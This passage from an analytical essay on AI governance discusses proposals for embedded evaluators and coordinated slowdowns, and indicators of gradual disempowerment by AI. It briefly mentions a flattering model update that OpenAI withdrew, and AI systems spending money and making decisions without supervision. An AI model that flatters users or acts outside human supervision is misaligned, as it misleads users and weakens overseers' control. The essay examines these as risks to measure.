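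Amodei proposes starting with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. They could report whether the company was keeping its promises, which matters because a company will wait only if it can tell that its competitors are waiting too. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would later seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman also promised to admit evaluators.

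The later steps are harder. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. He wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, but he also wants to ask China to cooperate eventually. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The claim that no agreement will come in time looks plausible so far, but it is a forecast about politics, which a worse accident than July's could change quickly.

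### Observations that would change these judgements

The share of national income that goes to workers is probably the most useful indicator of gradual disempowerment. A large fall from its usual 60%, while output kept growing, would support the claim that the economy can do without people. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. Confidence in this scenario should fall if firms that keep people in charge compete successfully with automated rivals, or if governments take decisions back from AI systems without losing much.

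An absence of serious failures would be hard to interpret because, as Christiano points out, people who fix small failures promptly may never get a medium-sized warning before a large one. Measuring how long corrections take would be more informative. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering update within days, whereas Facebook's staff were still struggling with its engagement metric years after they had identified the problem. If corrections became slower and more expensive as companies relied more on AI, that would be a bad sign even if they all succeeded.

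Testing the argument about shared knowledge would take experiments on groups. Researchers could give whole schools or workplaces either the same assistant or a mixture of different ones, plant a few errors, and see how many the groups caught. The argument would be much stronger if groups that shared an assistant missed more errors or took longer to find them, and weaker if members of these groups caught more errors than people without assistants.

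To judge whether companies are racing, outsiders need to know how long they test each model, what problems they find, and whether they cut testing short after a rival's release. Embedded evaluators could collect this information, if the companies let them publish it. A company that held back a strong model for several months and kept its customers would show that caution does less commercial harm than the argument about racing implies. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may become a test of this, although the company's later trouble raising money has several possible causes.
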